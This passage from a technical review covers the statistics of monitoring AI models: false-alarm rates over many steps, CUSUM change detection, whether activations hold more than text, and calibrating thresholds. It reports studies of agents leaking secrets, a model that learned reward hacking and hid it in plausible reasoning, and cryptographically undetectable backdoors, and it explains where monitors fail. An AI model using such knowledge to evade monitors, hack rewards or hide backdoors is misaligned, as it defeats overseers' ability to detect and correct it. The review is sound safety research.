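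1 − (1 − p)^n

A false-alarm rate of 5% per step becomes 40% over ten steps and 64% over twenty. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) derives this for attacks split into harmless-looking fragments, and adds that checking more fragments catches more attacks mainly by allowing more false alarms, unless the extra fragments contain new evidence.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a linear probe on an AI agent that held a secret, such as a software access token, that its operator had told it never to share. A second agent kept asking for the secret over as many as 20 rounds, and the probe read the first agent's activations each time it was about to write something. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign calls to the model, the probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. But the test episodes averaged about 20 scored calls each,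 and Raghav found that halting an agent at any alarm would stop most benign episodes.

Alarms often cluster, because a benign task that triggers one alarm is likely to trigger more. This makes the FPR per task lower than the formula gives. Whatever the dependence between steps, the FPR per task never exceeds n·p, so an operator can always divide the permitted FPR by the number of steps to get a safe limit for each step. To allow one false alarm per million tasks of 100 steps, the operator would set that limit at one in 100 million. In the Gaussian case, a test that catches 90% of misbehaviour at an FPR of one in a million would catch 66% at the stricter limit.

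*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which monitors image generators over many steps, discusses both this division and a less wasteful option. In the second, developers take the highest score from each benign record in the calibration set and set the threshold so that only the permitted share of those maxima exceed it. This accounts for clustered alarms, since ten alarms in one record count once.

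A running likelihood ratio avoids the problem. On benign data, the ratio for the record so far averages 1 at every step, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A threshold of one million therefore gives an FPR of at most one in a million per record, however long the record is. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) used this principle to build *E-valuator*, a monitor for AI agents. They had to estimate the ratio, which loses the guarantee, so they set the threshold using the highest value the estimated ratio reached in each benign record. Across six data sets and three agents, they report better control of false alarms and more detections than with thresholds on the raw scores.

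Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, doubt that combining successive scores is worth the added complexity. They compared this approach with a single threshold on the latest score, calibrated over whole sequences, on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations. The single threshold was competitive and raised alarms earlier, about halfway through an incorrect solution. One likely reason is that the scoring models processed all the text so far at each step, so the latest score already combined the earlier evidence. The comparison included false-alarm tolerances of 5% and 10%, and it doesn't show which method would work better at one in a million.

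### Misbehaviour that begins partway through

If a model behaves well for a while and then starts to misbehave, a plain sum of log ratios reacts too slowly. In the Gaussian example with d = 1, each benign token lowers the sum by 0.5 on average. After 1,000 benign tokens the sum is around −500, so the model would have to misbehave for another 1,000 tokens to bring it back to zero.

The standard remedy is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for continuous inspection. It adds each new log ratio but never lets the total fall below zero:

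S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln L(x_t))

The monitor raises an alarm when the total S_t reaches a threshold h. Good behaviour keeps S_t near zero, so old benign tokens can't cancel out new evidence.

False alarms need a different measure here, because a monitor that runs forever will eventually raise one. The usual choice is γ, the average number of benign tokens before a false alarm. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, recount the main results. When γ is large, the worst-case average delay between the change and the alarm is at least about

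ln γ / KL(P1||P0)

and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for Gary Lorden's measure of worst-case delay. Both results assume independent observations and known distributions. If developers know only that benign traffic belongs to some family of distributions, Ram and Ramdas show that the smallest KL from P1 to any member of the family takes the place of KL(P1||P0).

With d = 1 and one false alarm per million tokens, the delay is about 28 tokens. At that rate, about 1% of benign 10,000-token tasks would have a false alarm. Reducing this to one task in a million requires one false alarm per 10 billion tokens (γ = 10 billion), which raises the delay to 46 tokens. The increase is small because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, and the extra 18 tokens matter little if the misbehaviour continues for at least 46 tokens.

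The hallucinations Itkin studied lasted about 11 tokens on average. The best detector caught only 24% of them, and took 11.5 tokens to do so, even with a false alarm every 100 tokens on average in texts of about 120 tokens. The theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens. Most of the gap arose because the network's score captured only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 nats per token in its inputs. The formula for correlated data would have predicted a delay of 126 tokens, far longer than Itkin observed. That formula describes averages over many tokens, but these detections happened within a single stretch of correlated scores.

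Using a better score shortened the response time more than accumulating scores across tokens did. Checked token by token, a linear score took 30.8 tokens to respond and a nonlinear one took 17.9. Adding CUSUM to the nonlinear score saved another 4.5 tokens. A developer with a weak probe would therefore do better to improve the probe before adding CUSUM.

Accumulating evidence helps more when misbehaviour is slow. *SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to attacks that spread across many turns of a conversation, where the risk score of any one turn is weak and noisy. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses it for agents that drift off course so gradually that no single step looks surprising. *CURA* (2026) monitors agents that operate a computer, and it caught a larger share of failures on tasks where they lasted longer. At a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 10%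 of successful tasks, it caught 61% of failures on tasks involving several applications, where failing agents tended to keep going for a long time, and 22% on browser tasks, where failures ended quickly.

### Averages, peaks and windows

CUSUM is designed to detect a change that persists. Other rules suit other patterns, and the choice of rule can affect detection more than the quality of the probe does. As an example, suppose three rules are applied to a text of 1,000 tokens with independent Gaussian scores, each rule with a threshold that gives an FPR of at most one in a million per text. Misbehaviour raises some of the scores by the stated number of standard deviations.

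| Effect of misbehaviour | TPR, average of all tokens | TPR, highest single token | TPR, highest 50-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises one token by 8 | 0.0003% | 98% | under 0.01% |
| Raises 50 adjacent tokens by 1 | 0.08% | 0.001% | at least 86% |
| Raises all 1,000 tokens by 0.2 | 94% | 0.0003% | under 0.3% |

Each rule works well for one pattern and is almost useless for the other two. The average dilutes a brief signal among 950 or more irrelevant tokens. The maximum needs a very high threshold, because any of 1,000 benign tokens can trigger an alarm, and it can't combine small increases. A monitor could run all three rules, each with a third of the permitted FPR. This would lose about 1.1 nats, much less than choosing the wrong rule would.

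He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied this choice with real activations. They trained linear probes to detect requests for help with biological and chemical weapons in ongoing conversations. Earlier probes of this kind tended to raise an alarm whenever a few tokens scored very high, which also happens in harmless text that mentions a dangerous pathogen. One example is a novelist asking whether "Neo-Ebola" is a believable name for a fictional disease.

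The probes of He and colleagues average token scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. During training, different rules can be used to combine the window scores into one score for the conversation. One rule takes the highest window score, and another, called SWiM, gives higher-scoring windows much more weight. Their own rule, Top-K, averages the eight highest window scores, so a single spike counts for less. They also added a penalty for uneven scores in benign conversations. They measured the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, with the false positive rate on a logarithmic axis. The results below are for biology conversations with the model Llama 3.1 8B.

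| Training rule | Low-FPR area |
|---|---|
| Highest window | 56.5% |
| SWiM | 65.4% |
| Top-K | 78.8% |
| Top-K with penalty | 82.2% |

AUROC barely reflected the difference between SWiM and the full method, rising from 97.4% to 98.2%. The paper's main result is a 35.55% increase in TPR at an FPR of 1% relative to strong earlier probes.

Performance improved as the number of pooled windows rose from four to eight, then fell at sixteen. He and colleagues attribute the drop to weak or irrelevant windows diluting the evidence. The windows overlap, so eight adjacent ones cover only 23 tokens, and the method can still respond to a fairly short passage. Once the probe was in use, giving more weight to earlier windows did help. Its score is a running average in which the newest window has a weight of 10%, and performance fell steadily as that weight was raised to as much as 70%.

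Which rule works best also depends on the benign traffic. With the model Gemma 2, a plain average over all tokens did better than Top-K when the harmless examples were ordinary chats. When they were biology conversations, the plain average scored 26% and Top-K scored 74%. On general high-stakes conversations, which were about a tenth as long, simple averaging and similar rules often did better than Top-K. McKenzie and colleagues had found that probes weighing every token did best on these same data sets.

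He and colleagues found that long, technical, legitimate conversations remain difficult to classify, because sustained expert discussion can produce steady activation patterns that look like malicious planning. Requiring evidence from several passages filters out an isolated keyword, but it does not remove this shared offset. If the subject of a conversation raises the score in every passage, reading further only increases the monitor's confidence in the wrong answer.

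### A few bad items in a long record

An operator may also want to know whether a model misbehaves at all, for example over a month of traffic, without needing to identify each case. That traffic could contain millions of items, most of them benign even if the model sometimes misbehaves.

Let ε be the share of items that are bad. Each item then comes from the mixture (1 − ε)·P0 + ε·P1, and the monitor has to distinguish this mixture from P0. The relevant measure is the chi-square divergence χ²(P1||P0), which is the average of (L(x) − 1)² over benign activations. Each item provides at most

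ε² · χ²(P1||P0) nats

about the record as a whole. The square makes rare misbehaviour very hard to detect, since reducing ε tenfold reduces this ceiling a hundredfold.

For two Gaussians, χ² is e^(d²) − 1, or 1.72 when d = 1. If a fraction ε = 1% of items are bad, each item provides at most 0.00017 nats, so reaching 13.8 nats takes at least 80,000 items, about 800 of them bad. When ε is this small, the true information per item is only about half that maximum, so the realistic figure is nearer 160,000. Catching 90% of such records at an FPR of one in a million takes about 210,000 items. If the locations of the bad items were known, 37 of them would be enough. At ε = 0.1%, the lower limit rises from 80,000 items to 8 million.

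A second ceiling, ε·KL(P1||P0), is lower than the first when individual items are easy to tell apart. For the pair with d = 3.29, χ² is about 50,000, which makes the first ceiling too high to be useful. The second is 0.054 nats per item at ε = 1%, so the record must contain at least 255 items.

Researchers face the same statistical problem when they check whether a language model has already seen the questions in a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, treat the benchmark as a mixture of unseen and seen questions, and ask how many questions an audit needs in order to notice that a share ε was in the training data. For any test on m independent questions, they prove that

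TPR ≤ FPR + ½ · √((1 + ε²·χ²)^m − 1)

With ε = 1%, d = 1 and 1,000 questions, the TPR can exceed the FPR by at most 22 percentage points. Finding nothing in such an audit is weak evidence that the benchmark is clean. The same would be true of a monitor finding nothing unusual in 1,000 agent runs.

Shihab and colleagues also tested the theory on real models. They measured how far a detection score differed between questions the model was known to have seen and questions it had not, relative to the score's spread on the unseen ones. This predicted fairly well how detection would improve with more questions. But in all nine cases that passed their validity checks, the Gaussian formula they used to calculate how many questions an audit needs was unreliable at the small sample sizes it gave. Simulating the actual test gave safer answers. They also insist on counting several answers to one question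 as a single observation. Likewise, 100 runs of the same task may give a monitor far less evidence than 100 independent runs.

Pooling evidence this way can show that a model sometimes misbehaves, which might justify investigating or withdrawing it. It doesn't reveal which items were bad, and when each item provides only weak evidence, the result comes too late to stop any of them.

### One decisive act

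If a model can do the damage with one command, such as sending a secret or deleting a backup, the evidence may all be in the activations just before that command. Then n is 1, so the monitor gets no exponential reduction in error from repeated observations, and the limits for a single observation apply. The monitor can read many tokens and layers at that moment, but they count as one joint observation, and they add information only where they don't repeat each other.

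Earlier steps help only if the model's activations at those steps already contain information about later misbehaviour. In Raghav's experiment, the activations mostly did not. Among calls from the same scenario and round, the probe predicted whether the agent was about to leak the secret in the current call with an AUROC of 0.98. It was only modestly accurate at predicting a leak in the current round or the next, and weak at predicting whether the agent would ever leak.

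The monitor still has to check every step at which the act could happen. For a task with 1,000 such steps, an FPR of one in a million per task allows one in a billion per step. To catch 90% of single acts at that rate, two Gaussians must be 7.28 standard deviations apart, compared with 6.03 if the step were known in advance. The required KL rises from 18.2 to 26.5 nats, all of which must come from the step where the act happens.

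## Whether activations hold more than the text does

All the evidence counted so far came from activations. But a language model computes its activations from text, so a monitor could read the text instead. In one strict sense, activations provably can't add any information to the text. A probe can still be useful because it uses computation the model has already done.

### The information ceiling

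Write Y for the label: 1 for misbehaviour, 0 otherwise. The mutual information I(Y;X) is the average amount, in nats, by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y. According to the data-processing inequality, if a program computes A from O and uses nothing else that bears on Y, then

I(Y;A) ≤ I(Y;O)

Processing can lose information about Y but can't create any, whether it turns activations into a probe's score or text into activations.

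Gao gives a version for monitors. Let O be everything the monitor could observe, and suppose the activation is a fixed function of it, A = f(O). An observer who knows O already knows the only value A can take, so seeing A changes nothing:

P(Y | O, A) = P(Y | O), and therefore I(Y;A | O) = 0

Any alarm rule h that uses the activations A is equivalent to a rule h(f(O)) on the text O, which runs the model on the text and then applies the probe. So the best ROC curve for O is never below the best one for A, and an observer with unlimited computing power loses nothing by ignoring the activations.

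The proof works only if O contains everything that goes into f, which means the model's weights and the full context, including the system prompt, tool results and any reasoning that the provider hides from users. Real comparisons often leave something out. For example, a text monitor may get a shortened transcript. Gao asks researchers to state any such omission.

According to Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, activations give a monitor that has the model's weights no information it couldn't compute from the transcript. For a monitor that lacks the weights, activations can provide something new, since their values depend on the weights as well as on the text. Suppose there is an even chance that a supplier has fine-tuned a model to sabotage certain tasks, and the two possible versions give the same replies to ordinary requests. Those replies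 provide 0 nats about which version is running, while the activations could provide up to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which would be enough to identify it. An operator usually has the weights, but a second language model that reads the transcript doesn't use them, so activations may well give it new information.

### When P0 and P1 overlap

Suppose the text determines the label, as when a request counts as harmful if it violates a written policy. Each text then belongs to only one class. If different texts also produce different activations, each activation belongs to only one class too, so P0 and P1 don't overlap. The total variation distance is then 1, KL is infinite, and an ideal detector makes no errors, however low the required FPR. The divergence ceilings from the earlier sections still hold, but they don't rule out any level of detector performance.

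For labels like these, overlap can arise only after some step discards information. A probe does this when it reduces thousands of numbers to one score. A single activation may also have lost details of the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained language models to reconstruct a text from its activations at one middle layer. The reconstructions were faithful when the models received the activations at every token, and worse when they received the activation at only one. Requests for legitimate security work and requests for help with a cyberattack are similar, but their text differs, so when a probe confuses them, the likely causes are the probe, its training data or a change in traffic.

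No detector can remove the overlap that arises when the same state can lead to either outcome. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so a monitor that must decide before the choice can't determine the result. Take the illustrative service again, with 100 misbehaving cases among 10 million a day. Suppose that all 100 come from 1,000 cases in which the model is in an identical state and misbehaves one time in ten. This state is about 11,000 times as likely under misbehaviour as under good behaviour, but flagging it every time produces 900 false alarms for 100 true ones, and no monitor can tell them apart in advance. An FPR of one in a million allows only ten false alarms a day, so the monitor can flag about 1 in 90 of these cases and will catch roughly one misbehaving case a day.

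In general, the precision of an alarm raised before the model chooses equals the average chance that the flagged states lead to misbehaviour. There are two ways to avoid this limit. The system can hold a command until the model has finished writing it, which removes this source of overlap because the monitor can then read activations that already reflect the choice. Alternatively, the label can count every tempted case as a positive. An operator might reasonably want to know about all 1,000 of them, and under that label none of the 900 alarms was false.

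Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, bound the price of deciding early for monitors that read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, before its answer. Compared with a monitor that sees the answer, the best possible monitor of the prompt and reasoning loses at most

√(2 · I(Y; answer | prompt, reasoning))

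in accuracy. The loss can be large only if the reasoning leaves several answers open and the label depends on which one the model gives. Their example is reasoning that correctly describes a recursive algorithm, where the finished code may or may not crash depending on how it passes a large matrix between functions.

The label can also be uncertain. When Gemini played a secret agent reassuring the president, it was unclear from the text whether it was deceiving anyone or writing fiction. If half of such cases are deception in some sense that neither the text nor the weights determine, the arithmetic is the same as for a coin toss. But the text and weights together may determine a model's intentions. Denamganaï distinguishes truths that can be settled from the transcript from truths about the model's processing, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused its answer. The transcript alone may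 not be enough to tell whether the hint did, but someone with the weights can test this by running the model again without it.

### Information that a limited reader can use

An unlimited observer could simulate the whole model from its weights. A linear probe can't, and neither can a language model reading a transcript. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure of information for readers like these. Let V be the set of predictors that a reader is able to use. Each predictor f takes an observation x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each label y. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V achieves:

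H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−ln f[x](y)]

The V-information from X to Y is the improvement over predicting without seeing X:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller V, computation can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message about an enemy's plans. Someone with unlimited computing power can decrypt it, so the encrypted and plain versions contain the same Shannon information about the plans. For a reader who understands language but can't break codes, the encrypted version has almost no V-information, while the plain version may have a lot.

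An example shows how a layer of a network can do the same. Let x and y be two random bits, and let the label be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A logistic probe, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, can do no better on these bits than always answering 50%, so the V-information is 0. Suppose an earlier layer has also computed the product xy. The sum x + y − 2xy is 1 when the label is 1 and 0 otherwise, so the same kind of probe can now get all 0.69 nats. The product added no Shannon information because it is a function of the two bits. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that, in general, such gains don't violate the data-processing inequality, since processing only makes existing information easier to use.

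Real language models behave this way too. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B had to infer facts that a document doesn't state, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. The model received either the document or another network's short descriptions of four to eight activations that Qwen3-8B had produced on that document. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of 32 ways of phrasing the question. Those activations were computed from the document, so the gain must come from the processing.

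A good probe result shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations. If the probe also beats a strong text monitor on new data, it has practical value over that monitor. Gao stresses that neither result shows that the activations held information the text lacked, let alone a hidden intention. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that direct comparisons between probes and text monitors have had mixed results. This is to be expected if the outcome depends on which probe and which monitor are compared.

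Researchers can estimate V-information from samples, whereas Shannon information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating V-information usually shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, but this guarantee is too weak to help when misbehaviour is rare. If misbehaviour is 1 case in 100,000, the total uncertainty about the label is only 0.000125 nats per case. With 100,000 labelled cases and log probabilities of up to 12 nats, the part of their error bound that comes from sampling is about 0.25 nats at 99% confidence, roughly 2,000 times that uncertainty. Their bound is a worst case, and real errors may be much smaller. Still, V-information from a balanced test set shares AUROC's weakness at low FPRs.

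### Signals that no efficient test can find

Cryptography shows that information can be present but practically unusable. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives two constructions. The first works on any model and makes it misbehave only on inputs that carry a valid digital signature. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, and no efficient test that only queries the model can distinguish it from the original. Someone who inspected the model's internals might still notice the part that checks signatures.

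The second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It applies to models that compute random features of their input and are trained by fitting a predictor to those features. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution.

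These results concern inspecting a model before use. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) treats a problem closer to monitoring, in which a defender sees one input at run time and must say whether it is the trigger. The defender can succeed when the class of functions is simple enough, but no efficient defender can succeed for general circuits of reasonable size if indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. When detection is hard in this way, P0 and P1 might not overlap at all, yet every computationally feasible probe would still be close to useless.

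The cryptographic results are weak evidence that probes must fail on a language model that picked up its faults in ordinary training. The constructions need an attacker who builds the concealment deliberately. The random-feature result doesn't cover language models, because they learn all their layers by gradient descent. The obfuscation result proves that undetectable circuits exist, but doesn't show that training ever produces one. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through bad training data differ in kind from cryptographic ones. The cryptographic results do rule out a general guarantee that probes will work, which matters more when the weights come from a supplier the operator doesn't trust.

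### Unavoidable and wasted errors

If a monitor performs badly, how much of the shortfall could a better monitor recover? Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measured this for language models that read transcripts. The test concerned a service with many customers, in which an assistant might tell one customer a detail belonging to another. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of benign cases that pass. The TV ceiling implies that it can't exceed ½ + ½·TV. If TV_H is the largest difference in probability that monitors with a given kind of knowledge can exploit, the shortfall from 100% has three parts:

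| Part | Size | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | ½ − ½·TV | Clean and leaking transcripts overlap |
| Knowledge | ½·(TV − TV_H) | The monitor lacks a fact it would need |
| Utilisation | ½ + ½·TV_H − balanced accuracy | The monitor fails to use what it has |

Xu could set the total variation distance (TV) between clean and leaking transcripts exactly. In the hardest version, the assistant states one of two equally plausible values, and a coin toss decides which of them belongs to the customer. Clean and leaking transcripts then have identical distributions, so the TV is 0. In the easiest version, the leaked value has the wrong type, such as a blood group where a delivery address should be, and the TV is 1. Mixing the two versions gives any TV in between.

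At TV = 0, all nine models performed at chance, the best possible result. At TV = 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9%. Recognising that a blood group isn't an address takes no special knowledge, so Xu attributes the whole shortfall to utilisation. Adding one sentence to the instructions, asking whether the value was of the right kind, raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8% but made no difference at TV = 0. In another control, the TV was also 1, but only someone who knew which value the experimenter had picked could detect the leak. The models scored 49.8%, and the whole shortfall was due to missing knowledge.

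Some leaks can be detected only by comparing two runs. When the models had to imagine what the assistant would have said if the other customer's data had been different, they stayed at chance (50.4%). When they were given a real second run and a rule for comparing the two, they reached 90.0%. The second run gave them information that they did not get by thinking more about the first. Activations might help in some such cases, because another customer's data could affect the computation without appearing in the transcript. However, Xu tested only monitors that read text.

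It is also easy to be wrong about what a transcript can't reveal. Two leading language models judged that none of the 40 scenarios in an earlier version of the benchmark could be decided from one transcript. But a count showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Fixing this overturned three of Xu's own findings.

Balanced accuracy weighs misses and false alarms equally, so it is a poor measure when alarms are rare. Replacing TV with the hockey-stick divergence E_γ, and balanced accuracy with TPR − γ·FPR, gives the same three-part split and lets the operator choose the weight γ on false alarms.

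Anwar and colleagues make a similar division for monitors of written reasoning. They prove that reading the reasoning as well as the prompt can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(2·I(Y; reasoning | prompt)). If the label Y has even odds given the prompt, the reasoning can provide at most 0.69 nats of information about it. A monitor needs at least 0.08 nats for 70% accuracy, 0.37 for 90%, and 0.64, nearly all that is available, for 99%.

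Reasoning can be informative about other aspects of the answer but not about the misbehaviour, which is what a monitor needs to detect. Real monitors also perform worse than the best possible one, and Anwar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to two sources. An information gap arises when the monitor mispredicts what this particular model would do after such reasoning. An elicitation error arises when the monitor would misjudge the answer even if it saw it. A monitor that uses the model itself to predict the answer has no information gap. Probes may get some of the same benefit, because they read the computation that leads to the answer instead of inferring it from outside the model.

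Their experiments show how written reasoning can become less useful to a monitor. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems with a faulty checker that accepted any negative number. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine, with correct intermediate steps, and then give a negative answer. A monitor reading the reasoning became much less accurate, even though the training did not reward fooling it. When the training also rewarded reasoning that helped predict the answer, cheating never became common on these problems. The theory covers only labels that depend on the prompt and answer, so it does not cover, for example, whether the model suspects it is being tested.

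### Does translating activations reveal anything new?

Some recent tools use a language model to translate activations into English. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting text conveys privileged information, which Li and colleagues define as information available from a model's internals but not from prompting that model. The translating model may instead recover the input text from the activations and answer from its own knowledge.

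Li and colleagues found plenty of support for the alternative. With Llama 3.1 8B, a translator trained to answer questions about activations got 64% right on a standard test of facts such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. The same model also got 64% when given only the text. With Ministral, the text-only version got 68% and the translator got 61%. They then fine-tuned a model on invented people with invented attributes. The model learned the facts, but two translation methods got none of them right from its activations. When they instead fine-tuned the translator on the invented facts, and not the model under study, the translator gave "correct" answers that can't have come from the activations between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute.

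Karvonen and Chua (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, report the opposite. Their translators, trained on a wider range of tasks, recovered facts and harmful tendencies that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that appeared nowhere in the input. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one network to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. They studied a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its own grading and to hide that it did so. AI auditors given the descriptions could identify the cause of this behaviour without seeing the training data.

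That result doesn't fully answer Li and colleagues, because the describing network started as a copy of the model under audit and could have drawn on information about the flaws in its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on the tests they use to track description quality during training, and that the descriptions often contain false details.

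A cleaner test holds both the text and the translator fixed. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a test, using models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. A translator trained only on the original model gave three different answers when applied to three fine-tuned copies processing the same text. Neither the text nor the translator's own knowledge can explain the differences, since both stayed the same. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of fine-tuned copies, translated the difference, and recovered the secret word for most copies.

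This fits the theory, because the secret word is in the weights, which the text monitor doesn't see, so activations can provide new information. The results of Li and colleagues also fit, because most of their first test concerned facts that any similar model would know. It is still unclear how reliably a translator reports what an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in an activation and whether a translator can put it into words, and describes translators with blind spots for particular concepts.

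Denamganaï tested this with the hint mentioned above. Two models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then again without it, which showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations. The translators' descriptions of the activations never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them could detect little of its influence once Denamganaï had removed a shortcut based on knowing the right answers. The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled examples of this property, while the translators had no information about which property was being tested. But the descriptions an operator reads are produced without that information too, so the operator shouldn't take a description with no sign of misbehaviour as evidence that the activation contains none.

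## How much data it takes to certify a low false-alarm rate

The best possible tests described so far assume that developers know P0 and P1 exactly. In practice, developers have a limited number of recorded cases and choose the threshold using a calibration set of benign ones. If they want an FPR of one in a million and have 10,000 benign cases, there is a 99% chance that none of them falls in the top millionth of benign scores, which determines where the threshold should go.

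### The smallest calibration set

A cautious team could score m independent benign cases and put the threshold at the highest score, so that none of them raises an alarm. The true FPR could still be above the target α, but only if all m cases fell outside the top α share of benign scores. Each case does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance that they all do is (1 − α)^m. To keep that chance at or below δ, the team needs

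m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At 95% confidence δ is 0.05, and for small α the formula gives roughly 3/α.

| Target FPR | Benign cases for 95% confidence | Benign cases for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.0008% (eight in a million) | about 374,000 | about 576,000 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

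A better rule for choosing the threshold can't reduce these numbers without assuming something about the benign distribution. For example, slightly more than a fraction α of benign cases might score far higher than the rest. If m is too small, the calibration set misses all of them with probability above δ, and any threshold based on the scores it does contain then has an FPR above α.

Extra confidence requires little extra data by comparison. A team that tries 20 monitors on the same calibration set and keeps the best one has 20 chances of being wrong. Dividing δ by 20 corrects for this and only doubles the number of cases needed. Measuring the TPR also takes much less data, because a useful TPR isn't tiny. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 independent misbehaving cases, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

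### Choosing the threshold by rank

Setting the threshold at the highest score among three million benign cases gives a true FPR that averages a third of the permitted one in a million, so the monitor misses some misbehaviour it could have caught. With a larger calibration set, the team can choose a lower threshold that allows a few false alarms in that set.

Sort the m benign scores from highest to lowest, call the r-th one T_r, and raise an alarm only when a score is strictly greater than T_r. The FPR at this threshold exceeds α only if fewer than r of the m cases fell in the top α share. For scores without ties, the probability of this is

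Σ_{j=0}^{r−1} C(m, j) · α^j · (1 − α)^(m−j)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m. The team uses the largest r that keeps the sum at or below δ. If no r does, even r = 1, it has too little data to set a threshold at all. The same rule has another form: the FPR at T_r follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, and the team checks that its 95th percentile is no higher than α. Tied scores can only make the FPR lower, as Gao shows. In Gao's worked figures, 100 benign cases let a team certify 5% with the second-highest score and 10% with the fifth-highest.

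For a target of one in a million at 95% confidence, the rule gives these sizes.

| Calibration cases above the threshold | Benign cases needed | Average true FPR, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 0.33 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 0.42 |
| 4 | 9.2 million | 0.55 |
| 9 | 15.7 million | 0.64 |
| 99 | 117 million | 0.85 |

The detection lost by using a lower false-positive rate than required is often tolerable. For example, two Gaussians with means 6.03 standard deviations apart allow 90% detection at a false-positive rate of one in a million, and about 86% at a third of that rate.

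The rule comes from Neyman–Pearson classification, which looks for the classifier with the fewest misses among those that keep the FPR below a set limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, designed it to work with any classifier that produces a score, provided the calibration cases were not used in training. They also simulated the obvious alternative of picking the lowest threshold that no more than a share α of the benign cases exceed. They set α to 5% and generated 1,000 data sets, each with about 500 benign cases. The true FPR was above 5% in about half of them, and cross-validation did no better. With 500 calibration cases, the rank rule would let 16 exceed the threshold, while the obvious method allows 25.

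The obvious method does even worse when very few false alarms are permitted. If a team has a million benign cases and picks a threshold that exactly one of them exceeds, the measured FPR is one in a million, but the true FPR has a 74% chance of being higher.

### What conformal methods promise

Conformal methods also use held-out cases to set a threshold, and they too make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Schirmer and colleagues tested one called conformal risk control. If k of n benign calibration cases would raise an alarm, it accepts a threshold when

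(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With k = 0, this takes 19 cases for an FPR of 5%, 999 for 0.1% and 999,999 for one in a million. These are about a third of the numbers above.

This method needs less data because its guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the next case. If many teams each calibrated a monitor this way, their FPRs would average no more than α, but an operator has only one calibration set. When that set has 999,999 cases, there is a 37% chance that the true FPR is above one in a million and a 5% chance that it is above three in a million. An operator who can recalibrate often might accept this risk. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a high-confidence version, which detected fewer incorrect mathematical solutions than the average-case version, as expected from a stricter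 threshold.

The conformal guarantee requires errors to move in only one direction as the operator raises the setting. False alarms meet this requirement when the setting is a threshold, because raising the threshold never adds a false alarm. They may not meet it when the setting is the length of the window over which a monitor averages scores, because changing the length could add some false alarms and remove others. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that when the requirement isn't met, the error can exceed its limit by almost any amount.

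### Repeated runs are not new cases

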